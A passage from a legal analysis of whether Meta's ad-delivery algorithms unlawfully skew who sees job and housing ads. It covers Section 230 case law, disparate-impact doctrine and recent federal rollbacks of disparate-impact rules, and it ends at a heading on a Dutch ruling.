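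Meta has been assigning more responsibility to advertisers. Its terms from 30 October 2026 make them solely responsible for changes that its AI makes to their ads, as Rijo reported in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (2026). In *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026), Southern reported that Meta later paused a separate update due on 20 November and that earlier ad terms were still in force.

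Pictures affect who sees an ad, so an automatic edit could skew the audience even if the employer designed the ad carefully. The new terms may settle who pays if Meta and the employer dispute the edit, but they don't give the employer any more power to prevent it.

### From the power to act to a duty to act

A duty to correct a skew makes sense only for someone who can find it and act on it. Meta can do both better than anyone else, and the VRS results make it hard for Meta to argue that correction is impossible, at least for sex and race. If Meta does less for job ads than for housing ads, as the hair-product experiment suggests, the reason is probably its choice of targets rather than a technical limit.

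It would be reasonable to require the platform to measure the audience of every job ad by counting people instead of views, correct large gaps, and tell advertisers what the correction costs. Requiring a perfectly even audience for every ad would go too far, because audiences vary by chance and some jobs have unusual requirements. The 12% increase is a real objection, since some employers would advertise less, but it is weakened by the fact that splitting the budget did better on the same $20.

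The employer's duty is smaller. It should check its audience report and honestly declare that its ad is for a job, because VRS depends on that declaration. Declaring this costs nothing directly, but an employer that wanted cheaper clicks might be tempted to disguise the ad as something else, and it would deserve blame if it did. The state agency could do more because Google let it target women, so it would have had less excuse for not correcting the skew.

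When a platform takes a control away from advertisers, it should take over the part of their duty that they needed that control to fulfill. Meta had good reasons to stop employers from targeting by sex, but it then became the only party that could deliberately show the warehouse ad to more women. If Meta has turned VRS off for job ads since June, an employer could see a more male audience in its reports without being able to tell why, and it would have fewer ways to respond than a year ago.

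## Whether delivering an advertiser's ad is the platform's own act in US law

Section 230 may stop a US court from holding Meta liable for a skewed audience, even if Meta is the company best able to correct it. The statute protects online services that publish other people's content. In the warehouse example, the employer supplied the ad and Meta chose who saw it, so a woman who sues Meta has to persuade a court that her complaint is about Meta's choice of audience, not the ad. US courts disagree about whether it makes sense to separate the two.

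### The three-part test

Many courts use a test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), in which a woman sued Yahoo for leaving up fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that Section 230 protects a defendant only if all three of these are true:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app.
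2. The plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Someone else provided that information.

Meta clearly meets the first condition. The second depends on which legal duty the plaintiff says the company broke. Barnes could not sue Yahoo for negligently failing to remove the profiles, because deciding whether to remove content is a publisher's job. But she could sue over a Yahoo employee's alleged promise to take them down, because the duty to keep a promise isn't limited to publishers.

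The third condition is complicated because two parties can provide the same information. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as a provider of it. A platform that helps develop an unlawful ad can therefore lose its protection for that ad, even if the advertiser wrote most of it.

### Neutral tools and material contribution

The leading case on what it means to develop content is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), also from the Ninth Circuit. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and choose from menus what kind of person they would live with. It used the answers to decide which listings each user could see. It also gave users a blank box for further comments.

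The court held that a website helps to develop content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the conduct. Roommates.com had done so by requiring users to answer the questions and using their answers to hide listings. It kept its protection for what users wrote in the blank box, even if discriminatory, because they had chosen the words themselves.

The judges contrasted this with offering "neutral tools". An ordinary search engine isn't responsible when someone uses it to look for a white flatmate. A housing site that let users filter their emails by their own criteria would also stay protected, even if some used the filter to avoid a particular race.

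Both sides in the advertising cases rely on this ruling. Hiding a listing from someone because of her sex closely resembles what critics say Meta does with ads. But Roommates.com openly asked users for their protected traits and sorted them by those traits, while the model that delivers the warehouse ad might use only the pages people follow.

The Ninth Circuit later decided that Roommates.com had complied with housing law all along. Goldman argues that this undercuts the 2008 ruling, because the site turned out to have deserved its immunity, but courts have continued to apply the test from that ruling.

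### Vargas and the tools for excluding people

In August 2021, Judge William Orrick dismissed the case against Facebook brought by Rosemarie Vargas, the New York mother who saw fewer housing ads than her white friend, on both standing and Section 230 grounds. He distinguished Roommates.com because its users had to apply discriminatory criteria. According to Goldman, Orrick found that Facebook's tools were "neither mandated nor inherently discriminatory" and that many kinds of advertisers used them.

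In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit reversed the district judge by two votes to one. The majority held that Vargas was suing Facebook as a "co-developer" of content. Facebook had chosen categories such as sex and number of children, decided which users belonged in each, and given housing advertisers menus for excluding those users. The majority thought Facebook was in one respect more of a developer than Roommates.com, because its software could infer traits that users had never meant to reveal.

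Facebook pointed out that advertisers did not have to exclude anyone. The majority thought this was a weak distinction because users of Roommates.com could also choose to accept everybody. Facebook also called its tools neutral because every advertiser could use them, not just those offering housing. The majority agreed that this made the case somewhat different, but Facebook had allegedly promoted the tools to housing businesses in particular, with success stories from a developer, an estate agency and a mortgage lender.

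Judge Owens dissented, but only on standing. He noted that Vargas had not identified any advertiser who had excluded her, and that the extra listings her friend saw might have been free ones, to which the targeting tools didn't apply. He expressed no view on Section 230.

Meta asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that Vargas had not shown any harm. MediaPost's *Supreme Court Turns Away Meta In Battle Over Housing Ads* reported that the court declined in February 2024 without giving reasons. That left the ruling in place but did not endorse it. Law360's coverage list, *Vargas et al v. Facebook, Inc*, ends that month, when the case was apparently headed for discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. No later ruling appears to have been reported.

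*Vargas* is of limited use for the warehouse ad. The appeal court's decision is non-precedential, so other judges don't have to follow it. Its reasoning on Section 230 also concerned tools that advertisers had used to exclude people, and Facebook had agreed to withdraw those tools for housing, job and credit ads before Vargas sued.

### Liapes and the delivery algorithm

In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.*, decided in September 2023, the California Court of Appeal went further because Samantha Liapes had challenged delivery as well as targeting. She described life insurance ads that went only to people aged 25 to 45, or only to men aged 30 to 49. She also alleged that Facebook's delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and sex even when an insurer had not asked it to use either.

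The court treated the targeting tools much as the Ninth Circuit had in *Vargas*. It then held that the algorithm made Facebook "more akin to a content developer", because the algorithm used people's characteristics to decide who would see an ad. The court distinguished an earlier case in which Prager University, a conservative media organisation, sued Google for restricting its YouTube videos. In that case Google had made an editorial decision about content, whereas Facebook had allegedly built a system that shaped the audience according to protected traits.

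Goldman asks what it means to "actively shape" an audience, and why a company that does so should lose its protection as a publisher. The question is fair, since an insurance ad has the same words whoever sees it. The court may have reached the right result, but "developer" is a strange label for someone who picks the readers. The court could have relied on the simpler ground that Liapes wasn't suing over content.

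The court also had to decide whether Liapes had adequately alleged intent. California's Unruh Act generally forbids only intentional discrimination, so a neutral policy that happens to affect women more doesn't violate it. The court rejected Facebook's argument that its tools were neutral, because they allegedly made explicit distinctions by sex and age. Liapes didn't have to allege that anyone at Facebook disliked women. A business that treats customers differently because of their sex can violate the Act even if it only wants to make money. The court added that evidence of a skewed audience could help prove intent but wouldn't be enough alone.

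That reasoning may not apply to job ads today, because Meta has said it was removing such data from the models that deliver them. If the warehouse ad's skew comes only from the pages people follow, the skew is much harder to call an explicit distinction by sex.

*Liapes* is a published ruling, so California trial courts generally have to follow it, and the state's supreme court declined to review it. But the appeal court had to assume that everything in the complaint was true, so it didn't find that Facebook had discriminated against anyone. It said Facebook could present its own evidence later.

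### Equal Rights Center and the act of steering

A case in Washington, D.C., raises the question about delivery more directly, because the plaintiff doesn't accuse any advertiser of excluding anyone. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in February 2025, alleging that Meta's software disproportionately steered ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to White users. Imana and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in their audits.

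The centre sued under the district's consumer protection law, relying partly on an alleged breach of the district's Human Rights Act. The consumer law lets a public-interest group sue on behalf of a class of consumers, in this case Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the district. The centre therefore avoided the problem that defeated Neuhtah Opiotennione in federal court, where she had to show that missing the ads had injured her personally.

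In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Her order follows a 2024 ruling by her colleague Judge Kravitz, who held that Section 230 protects a social media company only against claims for harm arising from particular third-party content. Williams concluded that the alleged harm came solely from Meta's decision to steer college ads by race. Nobody claimed that the ads themselves were harmful or false.

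Williams explained in a footnote, again following Kravitz, that a platform isn't immune merely because the harm would not have occurred without someone else's content. Otherwise Section 230 would cover almost everything a platform does, since most of that involves other people's content in some way. This answers Meta's possible objection that there would have been nothing to steer without the ads.

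Williams also relied on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a Ninth Circuit case about a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. The parents of boys who had died in a high-speed crash alleged that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court let them sue because they blamed the tool Snap had built, not anything the boys had posted with it. Williams regarded the delivery algorithm as the same kind of tool.

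Meta also argued that a separate, narrower rule in the Human Rights Act should govern the case. That rule forbids publishing an ad that indicates that a business will refuse people because of their race. Williams rejected the argument because the centre was complaining about who saw the ads, not what the ads indicated. A reader would likewise find nothing wrong with the wording of the warehouse ad.

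Williams also found that the centre had adequately alleged a disparate impact. A plaintiff at that stage has to identify a specific practice and connect it to a disparity. The centre identified Meta's use of the delivery algorithm and alleged that, as a result, Black users were more likely than others to see certain ads. Meta had argued that the centre hadn't alleged an unjustified impact, but Williams did not discuss what might justify one.

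The centre's other claim is that Meta told users its system chose the most relevant and valuable ads for them, without saying that their race affected the choice. Those statements were Meta's own, so Section 230 is a much weaker defence to this claim, which doesn't depend on whether steering counts as publishing.

Williams ordered Meta to answer the complaint by 14 August 2025 and asked both sides to propose a schedule by 2 September. The case moved forward, but she made no finding that Meta had steered anything. Her order is a weak precedent because it comes from a trial court and the most important point, how to read Section 230, was not really contested. Williams noted that neither side had asked her to depart from Kravitz's reading.

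### Rulings that treat sorting as publishing

The most important ruling on the other side is *M.P. v. Meta*, which arose from the murder of nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. The murdered pastor's daughter sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer by showing him racist material because such material kept users engaged. She argued that she was suing over a defective product, not over any particular post.

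The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case in February 2025. The majority reasoned that arranging other people's content is part of publishing it, as when a newspaper decides which stories to put on its front page, and that using an algorithm to do the arranging doesn't change that. Later that year, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

If all sorting is publishing, Section 230 also protects Meta's delivery of the warehouse ad. But the daughter's claim depended on what the posts said, since she would have had no case if the algorithm had shown gardening videos to the killer. A claim about the warehouse ad would not depend on how the employer had worded it.

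The Ninth Circuit has also protected recommendations. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a website recommended drug-related groups to a man who later died from heroin he bought through the site. The court held that the site's recommendations and notifications were neutral tools for communication. Judge Orrick relied on *Dyroff* when he dismissed the Vargas case.

Civil rights claims have no general exemption from Section 230 either. In 2008, the Seventh Circuit held that Section 230 protected Craigslist from a suit over housing ads in which users had written things like "no minorities". Goldman also cites a 2003 ruling in favor of the internet provider AOL. The Craigslist case shows that Section 230 can defeat a discrimination claim, but it concerned the content of the ads, so it doesn't settle whether Section 230 also defeats claims about delivery.

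### Scam ads

Meta has won several recent rulings over ads whose content was fraudulent. In the Ninth Circuit's *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), users who had lost money to scam ads sued for negligence and breach of contract, among other things. For each claim, the court asked where the duty came from and what it would require Meta to do. It held that Section 230 barred the non-contract claims, such as negligence, because meeting those duties would have required Meta to check other people's ads.

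The court treated the contract claims differently because a company's duty to keep its promises is separate from its role as a publisher. The trial judge later let these claims proceed and called the promises "unambiguous and well-defined", according to MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*. A user who could show that Meta clearly promised not to discriminate in delivering ads might be able to bring a similar contract claim.

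Two decisions by a federal judge in California show where a court may draw the line between an advertiser's act and the platform's own. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, scammers had run ads that used the plaintiffs' likenesses to fake their endorsement of certain investments. The plaintiffs argued that Meta's algorithm had amplified the ads. Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge easily rejected this argument, writing that the "core illegality" was the scammers' alone and that Meta's tools were content-neutral.

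He reached a different conclusion about Section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta*, which he decided at the same time. The plaintiffs there had fallen for a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. One ad appeared to show Kevin O'Leary of *Shark Tank* promoting a private group for stock tips. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had helped develop the ads. According to Tushnet's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), the judge found "relatively easily" that such help could defeat immunity. Goldman reports that the plaintiffs still lost.

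The litigation over impersonated advisers continued into August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* that Meta again relied on Section 230 after the plaintiffs had conceded a key point. At a hearing that month, a judge called Meta's arguments for dismissing the advisers' case "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

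In June 2026, Judge George Russell in Baltimore relied on Section 230 to dismiss a suit over fraudulent property ads on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Baltimore is in the Fourth Circuit, so *M.P. v. Meta* was binding there.

Santa Clara County, California, has brought a larger case against Meta over scam ads, which the county says earn the company about $7 billion a year. The county sued on 11 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over 'Scam' Advertisements* (2026). No ruling on Section 230 in that case appears to have been reported.

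The scam rulings help Meta less in a discrimination case than one might expect from their number. In *Suddeth*, the judge could say that the scammers had done everything unlawful and that Meta had only helped them reach people. The warehouse employer did nothing comparable, and the scam rulings don't make clear who is responsible when the delivery is the only thing wrong.

*Bouck* could also matter to employers because Meta's AI can now alter the ads Meta carries. If the AI replaced the warehouse employer's photograph of a mixed group with one of a man in a hard hat, Meta would have helped to create the picture. A court might then deny Meta immunity for that part of the ad, however it ruled on immunity for delivery.

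### Recommendations as the platform's own speech

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit took almost the opposite approach to *M.P.* TikTok had recommended a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died trying it. Her mother sued, and the court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation.

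A few weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that platforms engage in their own expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendation was therefore its own speech and not information that someone else had provided. The judges left open whether the result would have been different if Anderson had searched for the video herself.

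This reasoning fits advertising well, since few people search for ads. It would probably remove Meta's protection for delivering the warehouse ad, and a court wouldn't have to decide whether Meta had "developed" the ad. But the reasoning also applies well beyond discrimination. Nearly every social media feed consists of unprompted recommendations, so a court that wanted to preserve most of Section 230 might prefer a narrower rule.

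Other cases concern the design of social media. In 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state pursue claims against Meta over Instagram features that allegedly keep children hooked, such as endless scrolling and notifications. Meta has asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn a verdict that it and Google harmed a young woman's mental health. Meta argues that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

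The design cases support the idea that a platform can be liable for what it builds. But endless scrolling works the same way whatever the posts are about, while ad delivery involves choosing a particular ad for a particular person, which looks more like what an editor does. A court could therefore allow a claim about scrolling and still reject one about the warehouse ad.

### If the ad is lawful

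The table sorts the main rulings by whether the alleged harm came from the material itself.

| Case | Material | Was the material itself allegedly harmful? | Did Section 230 protect the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vargas* (2023) | Housing ads | No | Not at this stage |
| *Liapes* (2023) | Insurance ads | No | Not at this stage |
| *Equal Rights Center* (2025) | College ads | No | Not at this stage |
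| *Anderson* (2024) | Video of a dangerous challenge | Yes | Not for the recommendation |
| *M.P.* (2025) | Racist posts | Yes | Yes |
| *Suddeth* (2026) | Scam ads | Yes | Yes, for amplification |

The courts disagree more about their reasons than about results. *M.P.* and *Anderson* are hard to reconcile, but neither involved a discriminatory audience for lawful ads. In the three cases that did involve one, the most recent ruling on Section 230 went against Meta. Still, a judge who applied the reasoning in *M.P.* literally would probably have dismissed all three.

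Meta has a good argument from the statute's text. Section 230 protects publishers of "any information" that someone else provides, so it doesn't matter whether the ad is lawful. The definition of covered services also includes software that filters, chooses and organises content. Congress evidently expected online services to sort what they publish, which requires showing some things to some people and not to others.

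If complaints about distribution fell outside Section 230, plaintiffs could avoid it by redescribing almost any complaint about harmful content as one about distribution. Someone defamed in a post could sue over the algorithm that showed it to her neighbours instead of over the post itself. Meta could also argue that content matters even in the warehouse case, because nobody would sue if the same skew affected an ad for shoes.

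The plaintiffs' reply starts with the third part of the *Barnes* test. The warehouse employer provided some words, a picture and an instruction to show them to all adults, but not the decision to show the ad to men three times as often as to women. The complaint seems to be about the delivery, because it would stay the same if the employer reworded the ad but would disappear if Meta evened out the audience.

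The answers to the questions from *Calise* also seem to favour the plaintiffs. The duty not to discriminate applies to many businesses that publish nothing, such as banks and hotels. Meta could also meet it without checking what any ad says. Its Variance Reduction System changed only the bids, and advertisers declared which ads were for housing. Meta could still object that the duty would force it to change who sees which ads, and that this is a publishing decision even if nobody at Meta reads them.

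An experiment by Ali and colleagues complicates both arguments. They ran ads with pictures that software could detect but people could not see, and Facebook's software still sent the ads to different audiences. Meta could argue that its software was judging the content of an ad, as an editor would. The plaintiffs could argue that the advertiser had supplied only a picture, and that Facebook itself had inferred who would want to see it.

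For a lawful ad, the plaintiffs' argument seems stronger. Their rule wouldn't allow every lawsuit over an algorithm, because a court could ask whether the material would have been harmful no matter who saw it. Claims over a defamatory post or a scam would fail that test, while a claim over the warehouse ad would pass. But Meta's reading of the statutory definition is a serious one, and a court in the Fourth Circuit might feel bound to accept it.

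### What an appeal court would have to decide

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether Section 230 covers recommendations, but decided the case without answering. An appeals court hearing a case like the one about the warehouse ad would first have to decide whether Section 230 protects every decision about distributing other people's content, or only shields a platform from claims that the content itself is at fault. Under the second reading, the court would have little need to ask whether Meta's tools are neutral.

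Under the first reading, neutrality could decide the case, and the court would have to define it. A tool might be neutral because every advertiser can use it, because it ignores what ads say, or because it doesn't use anyone's sex or race. The court in *Vargas* rejected the first meaning on the facts of that case. The court in *Liapes* relied on allegations that Facebook's software used age and sex directly. Neither ruling settles whether a model is neutral if it uses only browsing habits but predictably sends job ads to men. Such a model would probably be neutral under the approach in *Dyroff*.

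If a court followed *Anderson* and treated delivery as Meta's own speech, Meta might argue that the First Amendment protects it. The closest precedent is *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), in which the Supreme Court let a city bar a newspaper from printing job ads under separate headings for men and women. The newspaper had argued that the layout was an editorial judgment. The Court replied that the city could forbid ads arranged to assist sex discrimination in hiring, because such discrimination was illegal.

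That precedent helps the plaintiffs, but it doesn't fit their case perfectly. The employers in Pittsburgh had chosen which heading they wanted, so the newspaper was carrying out their preferences, whereas the warehouse employer asked Meta to show its ad to everyone. This makes the skew more clearly Meta's doing, as a California court assumed when it dismissed Shah's claim against Woodbury University. But it also means Meta wasn't assisting an employer who wanted to discriminate.

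A clear answer may take years. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in the social media addiction cases that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give a company immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Meta therefore couldn't appeal at that stage. Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026) reported that the decision was unanimous.

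In federal courts in the western states, a platform that loses an early argument about Section 230 will now usually have to defend the case to the end before it can appeal. This makes weak claims more expensive to defeat and gives platforms a reason to settle strong ones, as Meta did with the Justice Department in 2022. A settlement may bring changes sooner than a judgment, but it leaves the legal question open. Vargas filed her case in 2019, and no court appears to have ruled on whether Facebook discriminated against her.

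## Whether an unintended disparity is unlawful

Even if Section 230 doesn't protect Meta, a woman who missed the warehouse ad still has to show that someone broke the law. If the law forbids only intentional discrimination, she will probably lose, because no one involved wanted fewer women to see the ad. The employer asked for all adults, Meta's engineers applied one formula to every ad, and the model that predicts clicks has no motives.

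A disparate-impact claim doesn't require an intent to discriminate. The US Supreme Court first allowed one in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These disqualified Black workers much more often than White ones, and the company couldn't show that they predicted who would do the work well. The Court held that this violated Title VII whatever the company had intended. Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991.

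### Applying the test to the warehouse ad

A disparate-impact case under Title VII can have four steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice.
2. She shows that it causes a disparity.
3. The defendant shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
4. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendant refused a less discriminatory alternative.

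Financial Services Perspectives, a legal blog, describes the test in HUD's 2013 housing rule as three-part and burden-shifting. The test combines the first two steps and requires deciding whether the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest.

The woman could challenge Meta's use of predicted responses to decide who sees job ads. Title VII normally requires a plaintiff to isolate the part of a process that harmed her, but she may challenge the whole process if its parts can't be separated for analysis. That could help the woman if she can't tell whether the retrieval model, the ranking model or the auction kept the ad from her. If she sued the employer, she would challenge its practice of recruiting through Facebook and asking for clicks.

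Meta may not be a proper defendant under Title VII, though. The statute covers employers, unions and employment agencies, and an employment agency is someone who regularly undertakes to find workers for employers. Meta could argue it only sells advertising. The Fair Housing Act isn't limited to particular kinds of business, so this problem is specific to job ads.

**The disparity.** The warehouse ad won 75% of its auctions for men and 25% for women. Federal guidelines from 1978 contain a rule of thumb for hiring tests: if one group's pass rate is less than four fifths of another's, the test may have an adverse impact. The women's rate here is only a third of the men's. A court needn't apply a rule about hiring tests to ads, but the rule is a useful check on the targets for Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS). If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and the variance is v, then

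**women's rate ÷ men's rate = (0.5 − v) ÷ (0.5 + v)**

A variance of 5% gives a ratio of 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule long applied to hiring tests, but a variance of 10% gives 0.67, which fails. A housing ad could therefore meet the looser of the settlement's two limits and still look suspect under that rule.

The employer would also point out that Title VII's main provision on disparate impact refers to "employees or applicants", and this woman never applied. But courts have considered claims about word-of-mouth recruiting, which also keeps people from applying, so the objection may fail.

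**The justification.** A prediction that men are more likely to click doesn't measure anyone's ability to supervise a warehouse. The employer would have a stronger argument that it needs an affordable way to find interested people. For a housing ad, Meta could make a similar argument about relevance. In the example, the skewed audience produced 11 clicks per thousand views, while an even audience produced 10. A court would have to decide whether that gain makes the practice necessary. If the predictions are wrong, the skewed audience may not produce more clicks at all.

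The alternative is to split the employer's $110 budget so that men and women each see the ad 550 times. This should bring 6.6 clicks from men and 4.4 from women, for a total of 11, the same as the skewed campaign produced for the same money. The employer loses nothing except possibly time. Meta bears most of the cost because it uses 1,100 ad slots instead of 1,000 to earn the same $110.

This makes the alternative hard for Meta to dismiss, especially since budget-splitting also did well in the tests by Imana and colleagues. But it doesn't help much against the employer, who can realistically only ask for reach instead of clicks or also advertise elsewhere.

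### The limits from *Inclusive Communities*

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it also limited them. A Dallas nonprofit had accused Texas of awarding too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in White suburbs. More than 92% of the credited units in Dallas were in areas where less than half the residents were White.

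Justice Kennedy wrote that a statistical gap isn't enough, and that the plaintiff must meet a "robust causality requirement" by pointing to a policy that caused it. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge ruled against the nonprofit because it hadn't identified a specific policy that produced the gap.

A plaintiff challenging ad delivery can rely on paired-ad audits, which are better evidence of causation than the nonprofit had. But the audits don't show how much of an ordinary ad's skew comes from Meta's software. If rival bids made women more expensive to reach, Meta would say the market caused the disparity. The plaintiff could reply that Meta designed the auction and decided to sell job ads in it.

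Kennedy also doubted that a single decision, such as where to put one building, would always count as a policy. That reasoning might protect a café that advertised once for a cook, but it shouldn't protect Meta, which uses the same delivery system for every ad.

The Court also wanted to leave businesses room to pursue valid interests. It said the law should remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", and that courts should prefer race-neutral remedies because racial targets or quotas could be unconstitutional. This may be a problem for VRS, whose court-approved targets include one for race. However, those targets compare an ad's audience with the people who were eligible to see it, and don't reserve a share of views for any group. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the targets, so no court had to decide whether the Court's concern applies to them.

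### The federal retreat

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) explains that the order directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, on the principle that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". According to the order, the doctrine also pressures businesses to balance their workforces by race.

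HUD announced in September 2025 that it would prioritise cases of intentional discrimination. In December, the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions in its rules for recipients of federal money. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* describes both changes. The departments of transportation and education rescinded their own disparate-impact rules in June and July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

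HUD's rule has changed repeatedly. The first Trump administration tried to narrow it in 2020, and the Biden administration restored the 2013 approach in 2023. Insurers challenged the restored rule, lost, and appealed. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026), a different court might well find the rule inconsistent with *Inclusive Communities*. On 14 January 2026 HUD proposed in the Federal Register (2026) to delete its disparate-impact rules entirely. This would leave the courts to develop the test, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026).

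The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its lending rules. Spencer Fane's *HUD Moves to Dismantle Its Disparate Impact Framework* compares this step with HUD's. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the EEOC had told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints about employment by the end of that month.

| Area | Federal action | Basis for a private disparate-impact claim |
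|---|---|---|
| Jobs | EEOC closed pending complaints (2025) | Title VII, which states the test |
| Housing | HUD proposed to delete its rules (2026) | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 |
| Credit | Consumer bureau proposed to drop the test from its rules (2025) | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, though the Supreme Court has never decided this |
| Federally funded programmes | Justice, transportation and education departments repealed their rules (2025–26) | None under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling |

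The retreat matters most for the rules in the last row, because only the government could enforce them. The old rules might have applied to recruitment by a public university that advertises on Facebook, because the university receives federal money. They would not have affected most private employers.

### What private plaintiffs and states can still do

An agency can't repeal a statute by ceasing to enforce it. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) has a misleading headline, since HUD had only proposed the change, but it correctly advises that disparate impact liability in housing survives through court rulings and that housing providers still need to check their practices for discriminatory effects. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* adds that deleting the rules would make cases more complex and the law harder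 to enforce.

A worker can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII after filing a complaint with the EEOC and waiting for permission to go to court. But she loses the help of an agency that can demand documents, which is a serious loss in a case about ad delivery because Meta holds nearly all the evidence. Title VII also limits the remedies for disparate impact to court orders and lost pay, so she can't recover damages for emotional distress or punitive damages. The lost pay from one missed ad might be small, so a lawyer would have little reason to take her case on its own.

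Older job-seekers may have no federal claim when an employer's ad reaches mainly young people by accident. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by applicants.

Civil rights groups can pool evidence and bring larger cases, but some depend on HUD for money, so private enforcement isn't completely independent of federal policy. In August 2026, a federal judge blocked a HUD plan that would have defunded more than 100 of these groups, according to *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (Glover, 2026).

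States can act without federal agreement. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care remained enforceable, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in recruitment in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. The Equal Rights Center's suit against Meta over college ads also relies on local law. But Trump's order directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules, so these protections may face challenges too.

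### Knowing about a skew and leaving it alone

If disparate-impact claims become harder to bring, plaintiffs will have more reason to argue that a platform intends a result it has measured and chosen not to correct. That is a reasonable use of "intends" in ordinary speech, because someone who keeps running a machine they know is hurting people can't easily call the next injury an accident.

Under US discrimination law, foreseeing a disparity is usually not enough to show a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a woman challenged a state law that gave veterans preference for civil service jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators almost certainly knew the law would favor men. The Supreme Court upheld it, holding that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of"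 it. *Feeney* interpreted the Constitution, but courts often use the same distinction in cases under civil rights statutes.

If Meta leaves job ads skewed because correcting them costs money, it is probably acting in spite of the effect on women. The same is true of an employer that sees every week that its ad's audience is 75% male and keeps the campaign because the clicks are cheap. Both may deserve blame, but it isn't clear that either discriminated on purpose.

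Knowledge can still be evidence of purpose. The Court accepted in *Feeney* that when an effect is inevitable, a court may infer that someone wanted it, but called the inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". The inference could be stronger if, for example, an employer cancelled only the campaigns that reached many women, or Meta turned off a cheap, effective correction without any business reason. The Justice Department's 2022 complaint against Meta relied partly on this kind of argument, but the case settled without a ruling on it.

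The rule is different when a decision uses someone's sex directly. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct and the employer was not hostile to women, but the Supreme Court held that it had discriminated by treating each woman as an average woman. By that reasoning, scoring a woman lower because her profile lists her as female is discrimination even if the model's predictions are accurate.

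A rule based on intent could therefore apply to a platform that uses sex as an input, but not to one that reaches the same audience by using browsing habits. If Meta has removed inputs such as sex from its US job-ad models, as it said it was doing, that would help it defend a case based on intent but would not necessarily make its ad audiences more balanced.

Treating knowledge as intent would also give platforms a reason not to measure their audiences, since the measurements could be used against them. A duty to check for skew avoids this problem, because a platform could not then use ignorance as a defence.

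### The Dutch ruling

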